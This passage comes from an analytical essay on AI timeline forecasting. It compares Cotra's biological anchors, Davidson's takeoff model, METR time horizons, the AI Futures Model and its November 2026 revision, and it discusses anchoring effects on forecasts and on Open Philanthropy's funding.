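The model's 2050 result depended on the assumptions that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 and that algorithmic gains would start late, come slowly and then stop. With measured rates instead, the median compute requirement for the medium horizon becomes affordable between 2030 and 2034. Epoch's Direct Approach also replaces the biological estimate of the requirement with one inferred from how language models improve with more computation. Its default settings give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of TAI by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Those defaults extrapolate past trends and are not the considered view of Epoch's staff.

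No event so far contradicts a median of 2050 for TAI, which Cotra defines as AI that could make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year. One of the report's defenders made this argument in a 2025 discussion of it and gave a personal median of about 2045. Alexander's statement that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible is about AGI, which most people expect to arrive before TAI.

The definition only partly protects the forecast, though, because it does not count slow adoption as a delay. Someone who accepts the measured trends and still expects TAI in 2045 must think that TAI requires far more computation than the medium-horizon estimate, that progress will slow sharply, or that something other than computation will delay it by a decade or more.

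A slowdown is quite possible, because spending on training cannot grow 2.6-fold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from $400 million in 2025 to Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP in about 2032. After that, cheaper chips and economic growth would increase the size of the largest training run by only about 40% a year. With the long-horizon median requirement of 10^38 FLOP, a project could afford to train TAI in about 2036 if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, or in about 2047 if they stopped improving when spending reached the ceiling.

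A forecaster can therefore still reach the mid-2040s within Cotra's framework, but only by choosing a high compute requirement and expecting growth in budgets and algorithmic progress to stall in the early 2030s. Cotra's 2020 forecast instead reached a date near the middle of the century by assuming slow and steady growth.

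## Later models used as reference points, and how they have been tested

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy adds AI's help with research to Cotra's framework, but keeps a fixed compute requirement as the threshold for transformative AI. Forecasters have since replaced that requirement with an estimate based on what AI systems can already do. This estimate doesn't rely on comparisons with the human brain, but a forecaster still has to decide how capable AI must be to count as transformative.

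### AI that speeds up its own research

Davidson forecasts AGI, meaning AI that can readily do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. By default, he assumes that training it would take 10^36 FLOP with early-2020s algorithms, a figure between Cotra's medians for the medium and long horizons.

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a fixed rate until they reach a limit. In Davidson's, the rate depends on how much research people and machines do. If S is the efficiency of software and R is research effort, the simplest version of the relationship is

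**growth rate of S = c × R ÷ S^β**

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the research effort doubles the rate of progress at first, but the rate falls again as software improves. Progress keeps accelerating only if R rises by a factor of more than 2^β each time S doubles.

AI can make R rise that fast. Better software and larger training runs produce AI that can do more research tasks. This raises R, which improves the software again. Davidson models chip research similarly, and he lets investment grow as AI becomes more valuable.

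The model therefore requires an estimate of how much work AI can do before it can do all of it. Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and he interpolates between the two. He expects AI research to go about 1.3 times as fast when AI does 20% of its tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40%. Simply reallocating researchers gives similar figures. If they move from the automated 20% of tasks to the remaining 80%, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as many people, and at 40% it gets 1.67 times as many.

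In his simulations, this automation makes the rise from 20% to 100% about 2.5 times as fast. If effective compute grew fivefold a year without the automation, an increase of four orders of magnitude would take 5.7 years, compared with 2.3 years with it.

Davidson's settings gave AGI in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post in which the AI Futures Project compares forecasting methods and then presents its own. Crox later brought full automation forward to about 2028 by changing the growth rates and the requirement. Epoch AI's GATE model follows the same approach as Davidson's, and its median settings give 2034.

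Yudkowsky's objection to biological comparisons applies to two parts of Davidson's model. The compute requirement comes from the same method as Cotra's, and one of the arguments about the 10,000-fold gap also starts from brains. A human brain has about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's. A network three times as large also needs about three times as much data, so it takes roughly ten times the computation to train. If chimpanzees could not do even 20% of human tasks, the gap might be as small as tenfold. Davidson weighs this against evidence that AI's abilities are uneven, since it seems likely to master some language benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training than others. Later forecasters have relied much more on this kind of evidence, which comes from machines.

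### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of the later models use METR's time horizon measurement. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, in The Indian Express, describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of it, and AI companies competing for the highest score.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers first timed skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time a person needs. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

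**P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)**

Here h is the horizon, the task length at which success is 50%, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because task length is measured in human time, METR could put very different tests on one chart. The shortest tasks in the original collection were 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, and the longest were research problems that take an expert eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

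A model's horizon depends on the success rate a forecaster asks for. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5, which give a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those numbers imply that b is about 0.8, so GPT-5 would complete about one in eight tasks that were ten times as long as its 50% horizon. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do half of everything a person does in that time.

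### From a horizon to a date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's latest figures. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If h is today's horizon, d the doubling time and H the horizon that the forecaster thinks a milestone requires, the wait is

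**d × log₂(H ÷ h)**

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 74 times the current horizon. Reaching it would take 6.2 doublings, or 22 months, so the date is October 2028. The table gives other targets and repeats each calculation with the seven-month doubling time that METR found for 2019 to 2025.

| Target horizon, at 50% success | Doublings needed | Date if d is 3.6 months | Date if d is 7 months |
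|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One working year | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | 7.8 | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 100 working years | 12.9 | September 2030 | May 2034 |

Requiring 80% success instead would add about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the current pace, if the gap between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5.

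The right growth rate is debatable. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its tasks in January 2026, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and took this to suggest a median of three years to AGI. It also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, once it took up a large share of their computation. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar speed-up in several other measures but warned that it may be confined to tasks like programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

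The horizon has become harder to measure as models improve. When METR (2026) released the revised task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend changes somewhat with the mix of tasks. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The range is wide because too few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. At 3.6 months per doubling, the ends of that range differ by 13 months of progress.

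METR's November update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extrapolates from the 27-hour figure is therefore extrapolating from the kind of work AI does best.

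### AI 2027 and its bending curve

The AI Futures Project used time horizons in the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that it published in April 2025. The forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that would help a leading company as much as if every one of its programmers were as good as its best, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies.

One of its two methods extended METR's trend. With the median settings, this method gave September 2028 if horizons kept doubling at a constant rate, and January 2027 if they grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

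In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Among its targets were the assumed shape of this curve, its insensitivity to the starting point and its fit to past data. Some simple numbers show why these objections matter. Suppose the next doubling takes five months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The waits then add up to

**5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months**

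Any number of further doublings fits within 50 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period. The table shows how long it takes to reach a horizon of one working year from various starting points.

| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 55 months | 34 months |
| One minute | 84 months | 42 months |
| One second | 114 months | 45 months |
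| One millionth of a second | 214 months | 49 months |

On the bending curve, the forecast date is only 15 months later if today's AI can barely do anything than if it can already do an hour's work. METR's measurement of today's ability therefore hardly affects the date, which depends almost entirely on the current doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

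The same curve also implies how long past doublings took. If the next doubling takes five months, the previous ten must have taken 93 months in total, whereas METR's trend of one doubling every seven months covers ten doublings in 70 months. If the next doubling takes four months, the total falls to 75, so a curve of this shape can roughly match the overall pace if its current doubling time and rate of shortening are consistent with each other. A forecaster who picks the two separately may easily choose a pair that contradicts the past trend.

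The AI Futures Project still prefers a superexponential curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite, which cannot happen with a constant doubling time. This argument supports some bend in the curve but doesn't establish how sharp it is. If each doubling took 1% less time than the last, rather than 10% less, the horizon would become infinite in 42 years instead of four. That curve would look almost straight for the next decade and be equally consistent with the argument.

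The superexponential curve has held up fairly well so far. In August 2025 a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* took GPT-5's 25-minute result as strong evidence against it, because the curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but the curve seems to have been early by months rather than years.

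The forecasters did find serious errors elsewhere in their forecast. It had left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled research effort, software would improve twice as fast forever, as if β in Davidson's equation were zero. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help with research before AI could take over all coding.

In December 2025 they replaced the model. With Lifland's median settings, the date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of that shift came from correcting the effect of early automation. Slower growth in computing power and staff added one year, and so did accounting for the computation that experiments need. Changed settings, mainly for the horizon trend, added the last year, of which only 0.6 years came from horizons having grown more slowly than expected. The forecast therefore moved mostly because they had rethought the model,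 with little of the change due to AI's actual progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, combines Davidson's feedback loop with METR's trend. It works in four steps:

1. The forecaster chooses a time horizon that would be long enough for an Automated Coder, which could replace a company's programmers.
2. The model extends the relationship between time horizon and effective compute until it reaches that horizon, and reads off the effective compute required.
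3. It projects the company's computing power, staff and software, including the help that AI gives to research.
4. The Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement.

It then estimates how long AI will take to acquire "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. A Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human's research taste and makes every human researcher at the company unnecessary. The authors run the model many times with different settings to get a probability for each year. They say that data supports only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

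They also state personal medians, which differ from the model's.

| Forecast | Milestone | Model's median | Forecaster's own median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

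Lifland added time for mistakes he had not yet found and for possible shortages of training data. He was encouraged by his experience with AI 2027, when he had also chosen a later date than the model's and soon came to think his own was better. Kokotajlo pushed his dates back a year out of caution, but he also mentioned private information that suggested earlier dates and said he expected to shorten his timelines somewhat once he knew more. Under the rule that Yudkowsky applied to Cotra, Kokotajlo should already have shortened them.

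Kokotajlo's median moved to mid 2028 in April 2026, after he and his colleagues cut his estimate of the current doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. He also shortened the horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The faster rate saves more time when more doublings remain. For example, eight doublings would take 32 months instead of 44.

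### The target horizon as the new brain figure

Nobody has observed the horizon at which AI can replace a company's programmers, or the computation needed to train TAI. In December, Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed this uncertainty among the "huge weaknesses" of the method and added that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. In their model, the target horizon determines how far the trend has to run, as the brain did in Cotra's.

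An error in the target shifts the forecast by fewer years than an error in the biological figure did. Kokotajlo's highest and lowest targets differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. That is three years of progress at the current pace, or six at the older pace of seven months per doubling. Cotra's uncertainty about horizon length alone spanned a factor of a million in computation, which would take a decade or more to cover on her trends. Forecasters can also revise the target as models improve. Kokotajlo did so based only on an impression, though one he formed from a working system.

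The shape of the curve matters at least as much as the target. When Kokotajlo ran the model with a constant doubling time and kept his other settings the same, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the constant version gave 2030. Lifland and colleagues say that people strongly disagree about how far the curve bends, and that this leads to vastly different predictions. Cotra's model doesn't involve this choice, and the main question about its trends was how fast they would go and when they would stop.

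Because of these weaknesses, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement in August. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5. Reaching ten times as fast, which counts as 9, takes a little over four doublings from that point. Uplift is closer than test-task length to what an Automated Coder would provide, but programmers judge it poorly. An earlier METR study found that people consistently overestimated how much AI was helping them.

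The other model extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in December 2025 and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The calculation uses no horizon or brain figure, but a forecaster still has to choose what level of revenue would mean that AGI had arrived, and that level is unclear.

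### Are the hours real?

A trend in time horizons helps predict the date of transformative AI only if an hour on METR's tasks resembles an hour of the work that AI has to take over. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that it does not, and that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. A computer marks every task, so none can be very open-ended. The models do not have to deal with other agents, rarely have to manage a limited resource, and seldom face consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR had itself listed the differences between its tasks and real ones.

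The complaint about timing matters little for the forecast date. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by only about four months at the current pace. One untested bias could make the doubling time itself wrong. If METR gave its longest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks are harder than their times suggest.

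Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This casts doubt on any growth rate measured while the best models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes. It affects the recent trend less, because the best horizon was already about an hour in March 2025.

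The hardest test compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their agents succeed at real research tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and Google's did so on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates of these time horizons from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the real and benchmark horizons grew equally fast, a 33-fold gap would delay every forecast date by five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam argues that the real horizon is growing much more slowly, so the delay keeps getting longer.

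The underlying numbers partly support that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting the type of curve METR uses through the middle of each range gives rough time horizons for OpenAI's own work.

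| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on the benchmark, but the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, so Naam's conclusion depends on requiring 80% success. The 80% figures are also less certain, because they lie well outside the two ranges that OpenAI reported. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents, and if they give better agents harder tasks of the same length, these figures understate the improvement.

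If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working year around the end of 2030, two years later than the extrapolation from METR's 27 hours. But a forecaster who switches to real work should probably also lower the target horizon. A benchmark horizon of a year sounds longer than a programmer's job requires, partly because test tasks are easier than real ones of the same length. If the 12-fold ratio between the two horizons holds, a year on the benchmark corresponds to about a month of OpenAI's work, which its agents would reach around May 2029. Most of the disagreement about how realistic the tasks are then becomes a disagreement about which target to use.

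### The revision of November 2026

In November 2026, METR published findings that could have contradicted the model in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that had alarmed Cotra. METR's researchers estimated the speed-up at about twofold, mostly due to AI, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They had last updated their forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. One such surprise does not refute a model, but the credence given to any rival that had put the chance at 40% should now rise at least tenfold relative to this one.

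They responded by relying more on simple extrapolations. They also kept the old model but discarded every run that did not show the 1.7-fold speed-up.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
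| Self-reported speed-up of researchers | mid 2028 |

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

February 2027 is the weakest of these dates. Filtering a model this way makes sense if the model is right and only its settings were uncertain. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs are the ones whose unusual settings happened to compensate for the error. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but they don't explain why progress sped up, so they can't indicate whether the speedup will continue.

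All the dates also depend on an estimate that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the part due to AI is smaller than 1.7-fold, and the old model's forecast was less far off than it appeared.

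In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months, and that some of them overshot.

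## Whether anchors change the forecasts people give

Forecasters who publish a model usually hold a median close to its output, as Cotra did in 2020 and Lifland did in 2025. They may have taken the median from the model, or they may have chosen a model and settings that fit an opinion they already held. This matters to critics because an invalid model does little harm if everyone who cites it would have given the same date anyway. Showing that a model influenced forecasts requires finding out what forecasters would have said without it.

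### What an irrelevant number does

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. The median guess was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. Yudkowsky retold the experiment in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a primer he wrote long before his dispute with Cotra, and added that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The strength of the pull is the gap between the guesses divided by the gap between the anchors:

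**(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36**

If an irrelevant year shifted AI forecasts this strongly, people who had just seen 2060 would give a median about eleven years later than people who had just seen 2030. Implausible anchors can also shift answers. When Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people when Einstein first visited the United States, the years 1215 and 1992 shifted the answers as much as 1905 and 1939 did.

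A reader of the primer who knew the later research said anchoring can arise in two ways. When people consider whether an answer is above or below a given number, they think of facts that would make the number about right, then rely on those facts for their own estimate. People can also start from a number they thought of themselves and know to be wrong. For example, when asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, they start from the sea-level figure and adjust down, but tend to stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that incentives and warnings made people adjust further from their own numbers, but did not reduce the effect of a number supplied by the experimenter.

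A forecaster who deliberately chooses a starting figure resembles the people in the Everest example, so taking care should help. Cotra chose such a figure for algorithmic progress, but she adjusted it in the wrong direction, whereas the usual mistake is to adjust too little. She lengthened the halving time in her source, and later estimates were shorter than the source's. Someone who reads "2050" in another person's report is more like the people watching the wheel, and trying harder may not protect them. But Mussweiler, Strack and a colleague reduced the effect by telling people what else to consider about the particular question.

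Knowing something about the subject also seems to reduce the effect of anchors. One commenter on the primer, who repeats the wheel demonstration in class, finds a smaller effect than Tversky and Kahneman did. Another ran a bargaining game in which students' randomly assigned valuations influenced their opening offers. When he told them that the item was a used Toyota, they split the gains more evenly. These reports are informal, but they suggest that 0.36 is too high for someone who has studied AI timelines for years.

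### Two wordings of one question

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how a survey words the question. A survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or it can name a year and ask how likely the event is by then. Both answers are points on the same probability curve, so a consistent person's answers should agree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers, found that the wording affected the answers to every prediction question. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that asking for a year produced timelines 57% shorter than asking for a probability. In a statistical model that also included the researchers' demographic characteristics, only the wording significantly predicted how long their timelines were.

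*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a much larger survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023.

| What the survey asked about | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task, asking for a year | 2040 |
| The same, asking for a probability | 2057 |
| The same, combining both wordings | 2047 |
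| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

The 17-year gap between the first two rows is larger than the shift in the median over the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The median for the combined question was 2060 in the previous survey, in 2022, and moved 13 years earlier in this one.

The gap between tasks and occupations is even stranger, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain it, but they noted that the question about occupations came after several others. Respondents had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away, much as comparing an answer with a number brings to mind facts that fit the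 number.

These results make it harder to compare individual forecasters. Karnofsky gave probabilities for three fixed years, whereas Kokotajlo usually gives the year in which he reaches 50%. If Karnofsky were as sensitive to wording as the researchers, asking him for a year in 2021 might have halved the wait he forecast, moving his median from 2060 to about 2041. Nobody has shown that he is that sensitive, but critics should not attribute the whole gap between two medians to the forecasters' models if the questions were worded differently.

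### Telling people a date or an argument

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment much more relevant to AI timelines. According to ScienceBlog, they surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024 and showed some of them forecasts of human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no date. People who saw earlier dates expected automation a little sooner, but most did not change their minds about when it would affect them or what the government should do. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that shorter timelines made people slightly more worried.

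So relevant forecasts moved people only a little, far less than an irrelevant wheel had moved guesses. One explanation is that people already have firm views about their own jobs, but few have any idea how many African countries belong to the UN. The experiment is good evidence that publishing a date does little by itself to change public opinion. It is weaker evidence about specialists, who read the reasoning behind a date and may have colleagues who take it seriously.

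*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed a more knowledgeable group, 111 AI experts, and presented them with arguments about AI safety partway through. It did not test whether any changes of opinion lasted. Only 87 of the experts continued past the arguments to the final third of the survey. If those who left were the least persuaded, the results would overstate how effective the arguments were. Any study that asks busy forecasters to read a long report faces the same problem.

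### What forecasters say moved them

Cotra's model may have become Karnofsky's main reason for his forecast without changing it. He called the model the biggest input to his thinking that did not rely on trusting other people. But in 2016, four years before Cotra's report, he already gave AGI a more than 10% chance of arriving before 2036, and in 2021 he still gave at least 10% for TAI by 2036.

Karnofsky has also described the effect on his median in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In the comments under his 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that Cotra's work had lengthened his timelines by showing him that some biological arguments for early dates were weaker than he had thought. He added that it may have shortened other people's. In December 2025, Yudkowsky posted *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, inviting insiders to correct his account. Karnofsky replied that his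 published forecast of November 2021 also broadly described his views for several years before that. Both statements can be true if the change was small, or if he had absorbed the arguments before the report was finished. He may also have misremembered his earlier views as closer to the 2021 forecast than they were, but checking that would require a dated forecast from around 2018.

Yudkowsky's statement that the report did not change his view at all is equally hard to check. In his first review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander said his update was not "literally zero" but that he didn't much care how large it was. His case is easier to interpret because Cotra's date was about the average of the forecasts he already relied on. When a model's date matches a reader's existing median, that median stays the same whether the reader trusts the model completely or ignores it.

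A large change of mind is not necessarily a mistake. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one commenter defended biological anchors as the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. He thought that someone with only vague opinions could reasonably be moved a long way by even a wild argument, if it had some connection to reality. Another objected that people can produce weak arguments for any date, so the existence of one reveals little. Bayes' rule makes the disagreement precise:

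**odds after = odds before × P(argument, if the claim is true) ÷ P(argument, if the claim is false)**

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2050, then reads an argument for that claim. If forecasters would produce an argument this good 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the reader should move to 53%. If they would produce one only 30% of the time when the claim is false, the reader should move to 75%. An experiment can measure how far readers move, but whether they move too far depends on how good the argument is.

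### Did the intuition come first?

Daniel Kokotajlo used Cotra's framework to reach a very different date from hers. He recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that he went through her spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. He considers his later work on short timelines to be built on hers. Another commenter found this claim weird and said that Kokotajlo's models were obviously not built on Cotra's. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says that Kokotajlo's main improvement was to throw out the biological part.

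Yudkowsky objected that if people can get either 2030 or 2050 from "biological anchoring", they should admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs they like.

Alexander's rough calculation, which assumes a fixed gap in effective compute and steady growth, shows how easily someone could do this. All the forecasts below start from 2020.

| Gap to cross | Growth per year | Arrival |
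|---|---|---|
| 12 orders of magnitude | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 16-fold | 2030 |
| 7 orders of magnitude | 5-fold | 2030 |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2.5-fold | 2030 |

A forecaster who wanted to reach 2030 could assume much faster growth, a much smaller gap, or a more modest change to both. In 2020, few measurements would have ruled out the third row. A reader who sees only the final date cannot tell whether the forecaster chose the inputs because they were plausible or because they produced the desired date.

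Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had, he believed, shifted his intuitions, and that he didn't think the intuition came first. He admitted that it was hard to say exactly what had caused the change. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he embraced this in his own work. He uses models to express and refine his intuitions, and sometimes changes them as a result, but the intuitions remain central. He promised to say so more prominently in future releases.

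His answer is candid, but the only evidence it gives for the order of events is his memory. Neither of them raised the possibility that someone who is generally impressed by AI progress will tend both to choose fast growth rates and to expect AGI soon. The inputs and the median will then agree even if the forecaster never tuned the model or learned from it.

Yudkowsky's challenge is strongest against anyone who offers the date itself as evidence that the model works. It is weaker against the individual inputs, because people can measure some of them later, whatever the forecaster's reasons for choosing them. Effective compute has grown much faster since 2020 than Cotra assumed, which counts in favour of a forecaster who chose fast growth then, even to justify a hunch.

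### Did the 2050 median steer Open Philanthropy's money?

Yudkowsky's main concern in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* was funding. He alleged that Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement around it, had used invalid reasoning to reach timelines that were too long, and that these beliefs controlled funding and crowded out better ones. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the views that would decide whether his own institute, MIRI, got grants. He asked for evidence that, before ChatGPT, anyone with a median under thirty years had real power over substantial sums, and said that tolerating internal dissent did not count.

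Some of the replies partly agreed with him. The commenter who defended biological anchors had worked at CHAI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded. He said that if one had to ascribe a view to the foundation in about 2020, a median of roughly thirty years was fair. But he said this made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders and researchers usually prefer to prepare for early arrival, when their work can change more. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made the same argument and thought most of the foundation's AI safety money had been aimed at shorter timelines. He pointed to the 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that the chance of AGI before 2036 was important to how highly the foundation prioritised AI. Karnofsky said that while he oversaw the work, from 2016 to 2022, he spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had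 ten, five or three years.

Whether this defence works depends on how much more a grant achieves if AI arrives early. Let p be the chance that TAI arrives by 2036, and let m be how many times as much good a grant does in that case as it would if TAI came later. The share of the grant's expected value that comes from early arrival is

**p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)**

Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022 provide two values of p.

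| Value of m | Share if p is 15% (2020) | Share if p is 35% (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 2 | 26% | 52% |
| 5 | 47% | 73% |
| 10 | 64% | 84% |

If m is 10, early arrival accounts for most of the value under either forecast, so the choice of median hardly affects which grants look best. If m is 2, changing the forecast raises early arrival's share of the value from about a quarter to about half, which could change a funder's priorities. The argument by Shlegeris and others is therefore sound if m is large, but they did not estimate m.

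In his first review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave a more practical reason for thinking the median did not matter much. He wrote that there were not many promising thirty-year research programmes competing with five-year ones, and that anyone who had either kind could expect funders to offer them a large sum almost at once.

Yudkowsky still argued that grantees learn what a funder wants to hear, and that work funded "just in case" tends to be harmful. The former CHAI researcher answered that Open Philanthropy had tried to avoid influencing grantees this way. He said a staff member had once refused to tell him the foundation's view because they did not want grantees to adopt it. He conceded that some communities deferred a good deal to the foundation anyway, but thought this was due more to its reputation for good judgment than to its money.

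Yudkowsky suggested that superforecasters, too, had sensed which answers the foundation wanted. Another commenter replied that the superforecasters had expected far cheaper training runs than Cotra had publicly predicted. People trying to please the foundation by agreeing with it would have given higher cost estimates. Yudkowsky suspected that the foundation secretly preferred critics with longer timelines, but he also came to think it somewhat more likely that the superforecasters had simply made an honest mistake.

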